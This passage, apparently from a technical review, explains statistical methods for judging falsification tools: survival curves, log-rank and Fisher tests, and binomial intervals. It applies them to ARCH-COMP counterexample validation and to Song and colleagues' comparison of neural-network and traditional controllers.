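The curve shows most of the measures above. Its height at 100 simulations is 0.40, so two of the five runs had not yet found a counterexample. It first drops below one half at 41 simulations, which is the median over all five runs. It ends at 0.20, so the success rate is 1 − 0.20, or 80%. The area under the curve up to 300 simulations is 124, which is the restricted mean.

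When all runs have the same budget, the multiplication is hardly necessary, since the height is the share of runs that have not yet succeeded. *Too much information* (2022) notes that the estimate reduces to this share when there is no censoring. Kaplan-Meier is useful when runs stop at different points. Suppose a sixth run crashes after 100 simulations. Counting it as a failure gives a success rate of 4 out of 6, or 67%, and discarding it gives 4 out of 5, or 80%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate counts the crashed run as still searching at 12, 40 and 41 simulations and excludes it at 227. The curve then ends at 0.25, so the estimated success rate is 75%.

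This is valid only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how the search was going. If a tester stops runs because they look hopeless, the curve will drop too fast.

The averages reported by Song and colleagues are enough to sketch part of the curves for the TD3 controller. The CMA-ES curve is at 0.60 or lower by simulation 100, since at least 12 runs had succeeded by then, and it ends at 0.47 at simulation 300, so it is nearly flat in between. The Nelder-Mead curve ends much lower, at 0.17. A curve that drops quickly and then flattens suggests that the remaining runs are stuck, which is a reason to restart sooner. If a curve is still falling steadily at the end of the budget, a longer run may be worthwhile.

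### Comparing two curves

Two survival curves from a few dozen runs will differ somewhat by chance even if the falsifiers are equally good. The log-rank test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Each time a run succeeds, the test calculates each falsifier's expected share of that success from the number of its runs still searching at that simulation count. If 20 Nelder-Mead runs and 14 CMA-ES runs are still searching and one of the 34 succeeds, Nelder-Mead's expected share is 20/34, or 0.59, assuming the falsifiers are equally good. The test adds up these shares over the whole search and compares the totals with the actual numbers of successes. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two falsifiers had the same true curve.

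Peltomäki and Porres believe they were the first to apply these methods to falsification. They report a survival curve alongside the usual success rate and mean, and use the log-rank test to compare falsifiers.

Their own falsifier, OGAN, starts with 75 random inputs. It then trains one neural network to predict an input's robustness value, and a second to propose inputs for which the first predicts a low value. In one experiment, they drew the first 75 inputs either by uniform random sampling or by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input variable into equal slices and draws one value from each slice. They ran each version 50 times on every requirement, with up to 300 simulations per run.

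On the gearbox speed limit, the uniform version succeeded in 41 of 50 runs (82%) and the Latin hypercube version in 35 of 50 (70%). A test on the success rates alone gives a p-value of about 0.24, while the log-rank test gives 0.014. The log-rank test gives stronger evidence of a difference because it also uses the timing, and the uniform version tended to succeed earlier as well as more often.

But they tested 14 requirements, and this was the smallest of the 14 p-values. With that many tests, at least one result below 0.05 would turn up by chance about half the time. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0036, and the p-value for the speed limit is above that. Peltomäki and Porres conclude that the sampling method has no significant effect overall, which fits the evidence better than a claim about this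 one requirement would.

Survival curves can also distinguish falsifiers that have the same success rate. On one test system, a neural network that holds a magnet at a set position in mid-air, Peltomäki and Porres compared the normal OGAN with a version that learned only from random inputs. When both started from Latin hypercube samples, both succeeded in all 50 runs, but one was consistently faster, and the log-rank test detected the difference.

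On the same neural controller, they also compared OGAN with pure random sampling. OGAN succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and random sampling in 43, and the log-rank test gave a p-value of 0.608. They interpreted this as equal performance, which may be too strong. Both methods used the same random numbers, so the first 75 simulations in each pair of runs were identical. Any success among them counts equally for both methods and can only dilute a later difference. A test on the success rates alone gives a p-value of about 0.06, so OGAN may well have a small advantage that the log-rank test was poorly suited to detecting.

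The log-rank test also works poorly when two curves cross. If one falsifier is ahead early and the other late, the gaps partly cancel, and the p-value can be high even though the curves clearly differ. The two searches on the TD3 controller may be such a case, with CMA-ES ahead at first and Nelder-Mead ahead by the end. A tester should look at the curves before relying on the p-value.

Survival curves also show what the success rate would have been with a smaller budget. Peltomäki and Porres cut their 1,500-simulation curves off at 300 and got success rates close to those from separate runs with a budget of 300. The curve for uniform random sampling also measures how hard a requirement is to falsify. For example, two gearbox requirements limit the car's speed over 30 seconds, as long as the engine speed stays below a given level. Random sampling falsified the one with a speed limit of 80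 and an engine limit of 4,500 in 86% of runs, and the one with limits of 50 and 2,700 in 4%.

All of this requires the simulation count of every run, not just the averages. Peltomäki and Porres could draw curves for the tools in the 2023 competition because its organizers had published the data for each run. They found no such data for the 2021 competition, so they could compare only success rates and means.

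### How certain is a success rate?

A success rate from 10 or 30 runs is an estimate, and an exact binomial interval shows how far off it may be. The interval excludes true success rates that would make the observed result too improbable. On the TD3 controller, the 95% interval is 65% to 94% for Nelder-Mead and 34% to 72% for CMA-ES.

Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates directly, gives a p-value of 0.025 for 25 against 16 successes out of 30. This is reasonable evidence that Nelder-Mead succeeds more often on this controller with a budget of 300, even though the two intervals overlap. The evidence that it uses fewer simulations is weaker. Putting the ends of the intervals into the restart formula gives 126 to 267 simulations per counterexample for Nelder-Mead and 149 to 605 for CMA-ES, even if we treat both means over successes as exact. The restricted means reverse the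 order of the published means, but they differ by only 16 simulations, and the standard error of that difference is at least 28, so they don't show that Nelder-Mead uses fewer simulations per run.

When no run succeeds, the upper limit follows from one line of algebra. If the true success rate is r, the chance that all n runs fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

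r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When no run finds a counterexample, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 26% for 10 runs and 9.5% for 30. A falsifier that finds nothing in ten runs may still succeed in one run out of four. When all n runs succeed, the lower limit is similarly 0.05^(1/n), or about 74% for ten out of ten. These limits avoid the zero-width intervals in Peltomäki and Porres. Their method is also a little optimistic when only some runs succeed. For seven successes out of ten, its lower limit is 42%, while the exact two-sided interval starts at 35%.

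The limits describe the search, not the controller. Simulated annealing and SOAR, a form of Bayesian optimisation, each found nothing in 30 runs on the TD3 controller, so each probably has a success rate below 9.5% there. But the other two algorithms found counterexamples on it 41 times. Estimating how likely a controller is to fail in use requires different statistics.

### Published advice on statistical tests

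The standard advice comes from software engineering, where researchers have used random search to test programs for decades. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) gives an example of why averages mislead. A tester draws random tests until one makes the program fail, which takes 24 tests the first time, 2 the second and 274 the third. The mean is 100, but none of the three runs took close to 100 tests.

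They also reviewed 16 papers from 2009 that used randomised algorithms. Half of the papers relied on a single run, and only six used at least 30. Only five used a statistical test, and none reported a standardised effect size, which measures how large a difference is rather than how certain it is. Their later journal article, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, extends the review to 2010 and reaches much the same conclusion.

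By these standards, 30 runs per search is good practice and the competition's ten is somewhat low, though far better than one. The number of runs a tester needs depends on the size of the difference they want to detect.

Arcuri and Briand recommend reporting the p-value instead of only whether it is below 0.05, a threshold they describe as a tradition inherited from the natural sciences. They put more weight on the effect size and its confidence interval. If two techniques require the same resources, they would pick the one that performed better, even with a p-value above 0.05, since the tester has to pick one anyway. This makes sense for choosing a falsifier, where a wrong choice wastes some computing time, but it is a poor rule for declaring one controller safer than another, because a wrong choice there could put an unsafe car on the road.

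They also insist on a comparison with random search, and use an award-winning paper on automatic bug fixing to show why. Its algorithm began with 40 random candidates, and on half of the problems it needed 41 or fewer on average, so the random start was often enough. The same check is useful in falsification. On one five-car requirement, OGAN, which starts with 75 random inputs, succeeded in every run with a mean of 25.7 simulations. Random sampling alone took 23.5. OGAN's low count is no evidence that its neural networks work, because most runs ended before it had trained them.

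The t-test compares means and assumes that the results follow a bell-shaped distribution. Simulation counts capped by a budget don't, because every failed run gets the same value. The Mann-Whitney U-test doesn't need this assumption. It uses ranks, so a tester can place the failed runs last without making up a number for them. Applying either test to the successful runs alone would repeat the mistake described at the start.

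The simplest effect size for the success rate is the difference between the two falsifiers' rates. On the TD3 controller, Nelder-Mead leads by 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 8 to 52. For the simulation counts, a common choice is the Vargha-Delaney measure (A₁₂), the probability that a random run of one falsifier finds a counterexample sooner than a random run of the other, with ties counted as half.

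The cruise-control example has 30 × 30 = 900 pairs of runs. Only Nelder-Mead succeeded in 350 of them, only CMA-ES succeeded in 80, and both failed in 70, which count as ties. Both succeeded in the other 400, where the winner is the run that needed fewer simulations. A₁₂ for Nelder-Mead is 0.43 if CMA-ES was faster in all 400 and 0.87 if it was slower in all of them. The two methods come out even if CMA-ES won 335 of the 400 (84%). It may have won more than that, given how quick its successes were. It would then be more likely than Nelder-Mead to win a single race between them, even though Nelder-Mead finds more counterexamples over 30 runs.

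## When does a reported counterexample count as a violation?

Normally the falsifier itself determines which runs count as successes. If its team has mistyped the requirement or loaded the wrong version of the model, it can report ten successes out of ten without finding one real violation. Abate, Althoff and colleagues report in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that several successful results in the competition were due to modelling or specification errors, but that there has been no cheating.

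### How the competition checks a counterexample

ARCH-COMP has checked submitted counterexamples since 2021. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, describe the first round. Each team submits the input signal from every successful run, and a separate program simulates it on a reference copy of the model. The program then checks three things:

1. Every value of the input lies in the permitted range.
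2. The resulting trace violates the requirement, as the team claimed.
3. The robustness value that the team reported agrees with the claim, so it is negative for a violation.

If v of n runs end in a counterexample that passes validation, the validated success rate is v/n. The competition publishes this rate beside the reported success rate.

The 2021 check did not cover the simulation counts or the shape of the input signal, such as how often it may jump. On the gearbox speed limit, ForeSee reported 31 successes in 50 runs, but the checker confirmed 14. The ForeSee team blamed a reporting error. The submitted data included runs with more than the 300 simulations allowed, and the organizers couldn't work out the true numbers.

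The 2021 checker also accepted as violations some traces that met the requirement. Two computers rarely produce exactly the same trace, so the organizers set a tolerance for most requirements, and a reported counterexample still passed if its robustness value was positive but below the tolerance. The tolerance for the gearbox speed limit of 120 was 1.2, so the drive described earlier that peaked at 119.6 would have passed if a tool had reported it.

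For the neural network that positions a magnet, the tolerance of 0.1 made the second check useless. The magnet may miss its target position by 0.005 plus 3% of that position. The target position is at most 3, so the permitted error is at most 0.095. The robustness value can't exceed the permitted error, so it was always below the tolerance. The checker would therefore have confirmed any permitted input that a team submitted as a counterexample, and it did confirm every reported counterexample to this requirement. Ernst and colleagues call the tolerance "somewhat loose". The 2026 report lists the same three checks but doesn't mention tolerances.

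### False counterexamples

A false counterexample is an input that the falsifier reports as a violation even though the system meets the requirement. FalCAuN produces them because it checks the requirement only at sampled instants, every two seconds for the gearbox and every five seconds for the five cars.

Suppose the gap between two cars must reach 40 metres at some moment. If FalCAuN samples the gap at 38, 39 and 38 metres, but it rises to 41 between two samples, FalCAuN reports a violation even though the car has met the requirement. Sampling can't cause false violations of an "always" requirement. If the gap must always stay below 40 metres, one sample above 40 is a real violation, although FalCAuN can miss violations that happen between samples.

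The results in Ernst (2022), *ARCH-COMP 2022*, fit this explanation. The checker confirmed all ten of FalCAuN's counterexamples to a five-car requirement that the gap between the last two cars never exceed 40, but none of its ten counterexamples to another requirement, that the gap reach 15 at least once in every 30 seconds.

Three gearbox requirements limit the car's speed only if the engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. This condition contains an implicit "eventually", because the limit is lifted if the engine reaches 3,000 rpm at any moment in that time. FalCAuN reported ten successes on each requirement, but the checker confirmed only two on the first and none on the others. FalCAuN had probably missed the moments when the engine passed 3,000 rpm.

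FalCAuN now records the highest and lowest values between samples, which solves the problem unless the requirement nests one temporal operator inside another. The problem remains in 2026 for one nested requirement, the five-car requirement on which CRLFal and ForeSee each had eight successes, all confirmed. FalCAuN reports ten successes, which would put it first, but Khandait and colleagues write that the check did not confirm its results, and they leave its validated count blank.

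### When the check itself fails

A falsifier can be right even when its validated count is below its reported count. One fuel-control requirement in the 2026 competition shows the range of outcomes. From one to five seconds after a sudden large change in throttle angle, the error in the air-fuel mixture must stay below 0.008. The throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees.

| Tool | Reported successes (of 10) | Validated successes |
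|---|---|---|
| ForeSee | 10 | 10 |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 10 |
| ConBO-LS | 10 | 10 |
| FlexiFal | 10 | 8 |
| ARIsTEO | 10 | Not given |
| ATheNA | 9 | Not given |
| Part-X | 10 | 0 |

ARIsTEO had found inputs with throttle angles just below 61.2 degrees. The file format allows only a limited number of digits, so the export rounded these angles to exactly 61.2, which the rules forbid. The checker correctly rejected the file, even though the input the team had simulated was a valid counterexample. The rounding matters because the engine's power mode begins at 61.2 degrees, and a separate requirement covers that mode. A year earlier, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same problem, with the checker confirming seven of ARIsTEO's ten counterexamples and seven of ATheNA's nine.

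In the same year, the checker found no violation in several counterexamples that ARIsTEO and ATheNA had submitted for the neural magnet controller. Manual inspection showed that the violations were real, so the organizers counted the counterexamples as correct. They had no time to find the fault in the checker, whose developer had left the competition. In 2021, the checker had the wrong time and input limits for one gearbox requirement and rejected correct results from other tools. The mistake came from FalStar, the competing falsifier that the checker was built into.

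Part-X, an algorithm in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, reports ten successes out of ten on this requirement and on a second fuel-control requirement. The checker confirmed none of these 20 counterexamples, and Khandait and colleagues don't explain why. Both requirements can be violated, since the checker confirmed all ten counterexamples that each of three other tools reported for each requirement.

Identical Part-X figures appear in the 2022 results. That year, the checker also rejected all ten counterexamples that uniform random sampling had found for the second requirement. Random sampling only draws an input and simulates it, so the search algorithm can hardly be the cause. A different version of the model or a wrong setting is more likely, and Ernst mentions that the 2022 check found mismatched model versions. ConBO-LS belongs to the same toolbox and now passes on both requirements, so the Part-X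 figures may be old results that nobody has rerun. Until someone reruns them, they are not evidence that Part-X can falsify these requirements.

A tester can narrow down the cause by comparing the falsifier's trace with the checker's. If the traces differ, the two programs must be using different models or solver settings, or the input must have changed during export. If the traces match but the verdicts differ, the programs are evaluating the requirement differently.

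### What a false counterexample does to the averages

Validation corrects the success rate, but not the time to first counterexample or the number of simulations. Part-X has a published mean of 34.3 simulations on the first fuel-control requirement, although none of its counterexamples passed validation, so that mean must be calculated from reported successes. FlexiFal's mean of 32.6 probably includes its two unconfirmed runs too.

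Counting those two runs as failures isn't quite fair either, because a false counterexample ends a search that might have found a real violation a few simulations later. The run is censored where it stopped, well before the end of the budget. A Kaplan-Meier curve can't fully correct for this, because the stop is often related to how the search was going. Many false counterexamples are near misses, and a search that has reached a near miss is probably close to a violation.

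It is better to check each counterexample during the run and continue the search if it is spurious, as ARIsTEO does with failures found on its surrogate model. The run then ends when the search finds a real violation or the budget runs out, so the usual formulas apply.

### Does a real violation matter?

An input that passes every check doesn't necessarily reveal a defect, because the requirement may be stricter than necessary for safety. Ernst and colleagues explain that the fuel-control limits were set to make falsification "possible but reasonably hard", and that the five-car requirements are artificial, written to study how complex formulas affect the search. These choices are sensible for comparing falsifiers, but the resulting violations may be of little interest to an engineer.

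A small change in the requirement can greatly change the success rate. The 2026 competition tested the same neural magnet controller with permitted errors of 3% and 4% of the target position, plus 0.005 in both cases. With the fixed input format, raising the limit from 3% to 4% reduced ForeSee's validated successes from ten to five and ConBO-LS's from ten to none, while GLLMPro still had ten. Anyone who uses a success rate to judge a controller therefore needs a reason for the exact limit, such as the distance at which the magnet would touch something.

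Success rates also ignore the size of a violation. Under a limit of 120, a drive that reaches 120.2 counts as a success for the falsifier and one that reaches 119.6 does not. To an engineer the two drives are nearly the same, since both show that the design has almost no margin. A table that gave the lowest robustness value from each run would show how small the margin is.

The input that produces a counterexample also matters. The gearbox model accepts any throttle from 0 to 100 together with any brake value from 0 to 325, and either can jump instantly between its extremes. One requirement is that the gearbox must stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after changing into it. For this requirement, ATheNA's handwritten score favours inputs with the brake fully on while the throttle goes from 35% to zero and then to 50%. With the fixed input format, ATheNA reported a counterexample in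 all ten runs, and the checker confirmed all ten.

Few drivers would do this on purpose, but some might do it by mistake, and a gearbox should arguably handle it, so the counterexample has some value. It still means something different from a violation during ordinary braking, and the success rate counts both the same.

Testers can deal with implausible inputs before the search by narrowing the permitted range or limiting how fast a signal may change. They can also write an assumption about the inputs into the requirement, for example "if the driver never presses both pedals at once, the gearbox must stay in first gear." An input that breaks the assumption then satisfies the requirement automatically and can't be a counterexample. Both methods require testers to decide in advance what the controller must withstand. If testers instead discard odd counterexamples after seeing them, they can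 dismiss real failures.

### From the simulator to the physical system

The competition checks counterexamples only in simulation. If the model has the wrong tyre grip or leaves out a delay in the brakes, the checker can confirm a violation that would not happen with the real car.

The robustness value gives some protection against counterexamples that occur only in simulation. Suppose that, for the same input, the real gap between two cars never differs from the simulated gap by more than ε metres. Each margin in the requirement then changes by at most ε. Taking the smallest or largest of several margins can't increase the change, so the robustness value also changes by at most ε. A counterexample with a robustness value below −ε is therefore a violation on the real car too.

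If a simulated gap is 2 metres too short, the real gap will also be too short as long as the simulator is accurate to within 2 metres throughout the drive. The gearbox counterexample at 120.2 is certain to occur in the real vehicle only if the simulated speed is accurate to within 0.2, which is less than 0.2% of the limit, and few vehicle models are that accurate.

A standard run stops at the first negative value, however small, so it tends to produce weak candidates for hardware tests. Testers who plan to replay a counterexample on a track should let the search continue until it finds a larger violation.

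In 2021, the developers of zlscheck, a falsifier that uses gradients, rewrote the competition's models in another programming language. They then replayed every counterexample on the original models in a second simulator and discarded those that did not produce a violation there. This made their success rates more trustworthy, but the published tables omit the discarded counterexamples, so they don't show how often the two simulators disagreed about a violation.

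A hardware test should report the share of validated counterexamples that also violate the requirement on hardware. If testers replay ten on a track and six violate the requirement there, the transfer rate is 60%, with an exact 95% interval from 26% to 88%. Sensor noise and weather differ between attempts, so each input needs several replays. The testers should also replay some inputs that passed in simulation, since a simulator can miss real failures as well as produce false ones. Missed failures are a particular concern when a learned controller was trained in the same simulator, because training may have fitted it to the simulator's errors.

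Even inside the simulator, a counterexample is a numerical approximation. Abate and colleagues note that a checking program can refute a claimed violation but can rarely confirm it as an exact behaviour of the model's equations, because the exact values are almost always irrational numbers. So a single validated counterexample proves that the controller violates the requirement in the model as the simulator computes it, whatever the success rate. Whether the real machine would fail in the same way depends on how accurate the model is and how large the violation is.

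## What did the metrics show when AI controllers were compared with traditional ones?

Song and colleagues presented the main evidence in 2022 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. They tested 32 controllers, nine traditional and 23 learned, first on random inputs and then with four falsifiers. They don't describe an independent check of the counterexamples, so the success rates rely on the falsifiers' own output.

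### Nine systems and 32 controllers

Companies usually keep their control models secret, so Song and colleagues looked for open, well-documented Simulink models that were about as complex as industrial ones. Of the nine they chose, five are examples published by MathWorks, which makes Simulink, and the fuel-control model comes from Toyota. The smallest, a steam condenser, has 56 blocks, and the largest, a water tank, has 919.

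Each model came with a traditional controller and a requirement that the study calls hard safety, meaning a limit the system must never break.

| System | Traditional controller | Hard-safety limit | Period (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Model predictive control | Gap at least the safe distance | 0–50 |
| Lane keeping | Model predictive control | At most 0.85 m from the lane centre | 0–15 |
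| Automated parking | Model predictive control | At most 1 m from the planned path | 0–12 |
| Chemical reactor | Model predictive control | Concentration error at most 0.5 | 25–30 |
| Rocket landing | Model predictive control | Position error at most 0.5 m | 14.8–15 |
| Fuel control | PI and feed-forward control | Air-fuel ratio within 20% of its target | 0–30 |
| Wind turbine | PID and a lookup table | Blade pitch angle at most 14.2 | 30–630 |
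| Steam condenser | PID | Pressure error at most 0.5 | 30–35 |
| Water tank | PID | Water-level error at most 0.2 | 5–6, 11–12, 17–18 |

In four of the systems, the limit applies only for short periods, so a violation means that the system did not settle in time. The rocket's limit applies for the last fifth of a second and covers only its position, so a rocket that hits the right spot at high speed would satisfy it.

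For each system, Song and colleagues tried several training algorithms, network settings and reward functions, and kept the networks that performed best. According to the study's *Replication Package*, training stops after 5,000 practice runs by default. For cruise control, each practice run lasted 30 seconds, although the requirement covers 50 seconds.

The traditional controllers kept the settings given in each model's documentation, so the comparison was between networks selected for the task and example controllers that nobody had retuned for these requirements. A PID controller that did poorly might do well with better settings, and a second network trained with the same algorithm might behave differently from the first.

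### Scores from 100 random simulations

Song and colleagues first drew 100 random input signals for each system and simulated every controller on them. They scored the results on hard safety and four other kinds of requirement.

| Requirement | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | The system stays within the limit | Share of simulations that satisfy it |
| Soft safety | The system stays close to a target, such as the lane centre | Average error and largest error in each simulation, both averaged over the 100 |
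| Steady state | The system settles in a narrow band and stays there for a set time | Average share of time spent in the band |
| Resilience | After leaving the band, the system returns quickly, in most cases within one second | Average share of departures followed by a quick return |
| Liveness | The system doesn't simply stand still | Share of simulations that satisfy it |

These scores describe typical behaviour better than a success rate does. If a car drifts out of the band four times and returns within a second on three of those occasions, its resilience score is 0.75. A falsifier checking the same requirement would report only that the car violated it.

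Some of the scores are more lenient than the requirements they are based on. The steady-state score counts all the time spent in the band, even if the system keeps leaving it, so a car could score 95% without ever staying in the band for the required ten seconds. The liveness requirement for cruise control is met if the car's speed reaches 1 at any moment in the 50 seconds, so a car that stops and stays stopped still passes if it was moving at the start. All the controllers passed, which is weak evidence that none of them was overcautious.

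Averaging also hides rare failures. Suppose a lane-keeping car's maximum drift is 0.1 metres in each of 99 simulations and 0.9 metres in the hundredth. The average maximum drift is 0.108 metres, far below the limit of 0.85 metres, even though the car exceeded that limit in one simulation.

On hard safety, the traditional controllers did at least as well as the learned ones in seven of the nine systems. They did better on parking, the wind turbine and the rocket, and tied on cruise control, lane keeping, the reactor and fuel control, where the traditional controller and at least one network had no violations in 100 simulations. They did worse on the condenser and the water tank, where the PID controllers briefly overshot the limit and the networks did not.

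The learned controllers did better on soft safety. Song and colleagues rate the learned controllers' average error as good in seven systems and their largest error as good in six, compared with five each for the traditional controllers. They conclude that learned controllers match or beat traditional ones in many cases but perform less well when one network has to satisfy several requirements or issue several commands at once, as with the rocket, which needs separate commands for two thrusters.

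Two controllers that both show zero violations in testing can still have different violation rates. By the formula given earlier for runs that all fail to find a violation, 100 simulations without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 3%, so one controller could violate the requirement on 3% of random inputs and the other on none.

### How the falsifiers changed the ranking

Song and colleagues then used four falsifiers to search for violations of hard safety: Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES from Breach, and simulated annealing and SOAR from S-TaLiRo. The table gives their successes in that order, out of 30 runs with the usual budget of 300 simulations.

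| System | Traditional controller | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3, 16, 2, 0 | DDPG: 1, 0, 1, 0; SAC: 1, 9, 1, 0; TD3: 25, 16, 0, 0 |
| Lane keeping | 30, 27, 24, 30 | DDPG: none; PPO: 30, 28, 29, 30; A2C: 30, 30, 29, 30; SAC: 30, 28, 30, 30 |
| Automated parking | None | DDPG and TD3: all 30 |
| Chemical reactor | 28, 30, 30, 30 | DDPG, PPO and TD3: none |
| Rocket landing | 20, 16, 13, 9 | DDPG: all 30 |
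| Fuel control | 0, 0, 9, 11 | DDPG: none; PPO: 30, 10, 0, 0; A2C: 30, 4, 0, 0 |
| Wind turbine | 30, 0, 20, 30 | DDPG and PPO: none |
| Steam condenser | All 30 | DDPG, PPO and A2C: none |
| Water tank | All 30 | DDPG and TD3: none |

The falsifiers found a counterexample for eight of the nine traditional controllers, all but the one for parking, and for 11 of the 23 learned ones. They found none for the other 12 learned controllers: all three for the reactor, all three for the condenser, both for the turbine, both for the water tank, and the DDPG networks for lane keeping and fuel control.

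Results depended heavily on the training algorithm. On lane keeping, none of the four falsifiers found a counterexample for the DDPG network, but each found one for the PPO, A2C and SAC networks in at least 28 of 30 runs. However, DDPG's parking and rocket networks failed in every run.

Falsification added the most information in the four systems where random simulation had produced a tie. The falsifiers found counterexamples for the traditional controller in all four. In three of the systems, they found none for at least one neural network controller, and in the fourth, cruise control, they found counterexamples for the DDPG network in only two of 120 runs. The traditional lane-keeping controller had passed all 100 random simulations, but the falsifiers found counterexamples for it in 111 of 120 runs.

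These two results are compatible. If 3% of random inputs violated the lane-keeping requirement, 100 random simulations would find no violation about one time in 20, while 300 would almost always find one. Song and colleagues didn't run random search with a budget of 300 simulations as a baseline, so their results don't show how much of the difference came from guided search and how much from running more simulations.

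The largest error in the random simulations was a good hint of which controller would be harder to falsify. It favoured either the traditional controller or the best network in seven systems, and in six of those the falsifiers had more trouble with the favoured one. This makes sense because a controller breaks an error limit when its largest error exceeds that limit. The traditional controllers for the reactor and fuel control had a low average error but a high largest error, and the falsifiers found counterexamples for both controllers.

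The wind turbine is the exception. In the random simulations, the networks did worse than the traditional controller on hard safety, but the falsifiers found counterexamples only for the traditional one. The two tests probably measured different things. The falsifiers' requirement limits only the pitch angle, whereas the random assessment also took torque, rotor speed and the response of the blades into account. The networks also controlled only the torque, while the original PID controller still set the pitch angle. The turbine result is therefore poor evidence that a learned controller is safer than a traditional one.

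A controller can also get a good hard-safety score by being cautious. The DDPG cruise control was the hardest of the four to falsify, but it kept the driver's chosen speed less accurately than the traditional controller. A car that always stays far behind the one ahead will rarely get too close to it. The falsification results don't measure how well the car keeps the chosen speed, so they need to be read alongside the error scores.

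### Opposite rankings on fuel control

The traditional fuel controller looked much harder to break than the PPO network when tested with Breach, but easier to break when tested with S-TaLiRo. In Breach, Nelder-Mead broke the network in all 30 runs and CMA-ES in 10, and neither broke the traditional controller. In S-TaLiRo, simulated annealing broke the traditional controller 9 times and SOAR 11 times, and neither broke the network. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since even the smallest, 9 successes against none, has a p-value of about 0.002 in Fisher's exact test.

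The results differ by tool, so the search algorithms may not be the whole cause. Nelder-Mead, run in Breach, needed an average of 6.8 simulations to find a counterexample for the PPO network, so many of its successes must have come at or near the start. The two S-TaLiRo algorithms found none in 60 runs, or 18,000 simulations. Breach may begin with unusual inputs that S-TaLiRo rarely tries, or the two tools may have searched different sets of inputs. Song and colleagues note that the tools use different techniques to improve their performance, but don't investigate this reversal.

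One way to get a single ranking is to judge each controller by the falsifier that needed the fewest simulations to break it. A controller that resists three falsifiers but fails quickly against the fourth still has a violation that is easy to find. The last column below uses the restart formula from earlier, which adds the simulations used in failed runs to the mean count for successful runs.

| Controller | Most effective falsifier | Successes | Mean count | Simulations per counterexample |
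|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, traditional | SOAR | 11 of 30 | 157.4 | 676 |
| Fuel, PPO | Nelder-Mead | 30 of 30 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Fuel, A2C | Nelder-Mead | 30 of 30 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Fuel, DDPG | None | 0 of 30 | – | – |
| Cruise, traditional | CMA-ES | 16 of 30 | 101.5 | 364 |
| Cruise, DDPG | Nelder-Mead | 1 of 30 | 144.0 | 8,844 |
| Cruise, SAC | CMA-ES | 9 of 30 | 98.9 | 799 |
| Cruise, TD3 | Nelder-Mead | 25 of 30 | 107.9 | 168 |

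On fuel control, the traditional controller took about 100 times as many simulations to break as the PPO and A2C networks, but the DDPG network was even harder to break. Because the traditional controller ranked between the networks, these results don't show whether AI or traditional control is safer in general.

The same is true of cruise control, where the DDPG network did best and the TD3 network worst. The order of the SAC network and the traditional controller is less certain, because the difference between 9 and 16 successes has a p-value of about 0.12. The DDPG figure is very imprecise, as explained earlier.

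This ranking is only as reliable as the set of falsifiers used. A fifth falsifier might find a counterexample for the DDPG fuel controller in ten simulations and move the controller from first place to near last.

### Equal success rates on cruise control

CMA-ES falsified the traditional and TD3 cruise controllers in 16 of 30 runs each, so their success rates were equal. But the successful runs took an average of 101.5 simulations for the traditional controller and 30.8 for the TD3 controller.

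Comparing means over successful runs is usually risky, as the earlier TD3 example with two falsifiers showed. It is safer here because both controllers were tested with the same falsifier and had the same numbers of successes and failures. Counting each failed run as 300 simulations gives an average of 194 for the traditional controller and 156 for the network. When CMA-ES found a counterexample, it therefore tended to need fewer simulations for the network, but it failed equally often on both controllers.

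Results from the other falsifiers don't consistently show a tie either. Nelder-Mead broke the TD3 network 25 times and the traditional controller three times, which is strong evidence that the network is easier to break with that search. Simulated annealing broke the traditional controller twice and never broke the network, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Which controllers belonged in the test?

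Song and colleagues write that they ran falsification only on systems that had never violated hard safety in the random simulations, but the published results don't fit this rule. The rule would be sensible, because finding a violation that random inputs find anyway is little evidence that a falsifier works well.

The traditional condenser controller, both parking networks and the rocket network violated hard safety on the first simulation of every run with every falsifier. If each run began with an independent random input, 120 violations in 120 first simulations would mean that at least 97.5% of permitted inputs violate the requirement, so 100 random simulations would almost certainly have found a violation. If each falsifier always starts from the same input, fewer violating inputs could produce the same pattern, but all four falsifiers would have to start from violating inputs.

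Song and colleagues also report that the traditional condenser and water-tank controllers broke their limits in the random simulations, and both are in the falsification results. Perhaps "systems" refers to the nine plants instead of the 32 controllers. The rule would then exclude nothing, because every plant had at least one controller with no violations in the random simulations.

The falsifiers' perfect success rate on the condenser's PID controller doesn't measure how well they search, because they found counterexamples without needing to search. It is still evidence against that controller, and the parking and rocket results are evidence against the controllers tested there.

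### Does falsification fall short on AI controllers?

Overall, the falsifiers succeeded in 60% of their runs on traditional controllers and 31% on learned ones. This seems to support Song and colleagues' conclusion that existing falsifiers are not effective enough on AI controllers.

A low success rate can mean either that the falsifier is weak or that the controller has no violation to find, and the study's web page on the experiment, *RQ2*, gives both explanations. It attributes failed searches partly to the choice of algorithm and partly to the networks' behaviour, which may give the robustness value more local minima (dips where a search gets stuck). It also treats the zeros on the reactor as evidence that the networks perform well, and describes the learned controllers as safer than the traditional ones in cases such as the water tank.

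One way to test the first explanation is to look only at controllers that at least one falsifier broke, because those certainly have violations. If networks were harder to search, the falsifiers should do worse on these networks than on the traditional controllers of the same system. Four systems allow the comparison:

| System | Successful runs, traditional | Successful runs, breakable networks |
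|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 18% | 15% |
| Fuel control | 17% | 31% |
| Lane keeping | 93% | 98% |
| Rocket landing | 48% | 100% |

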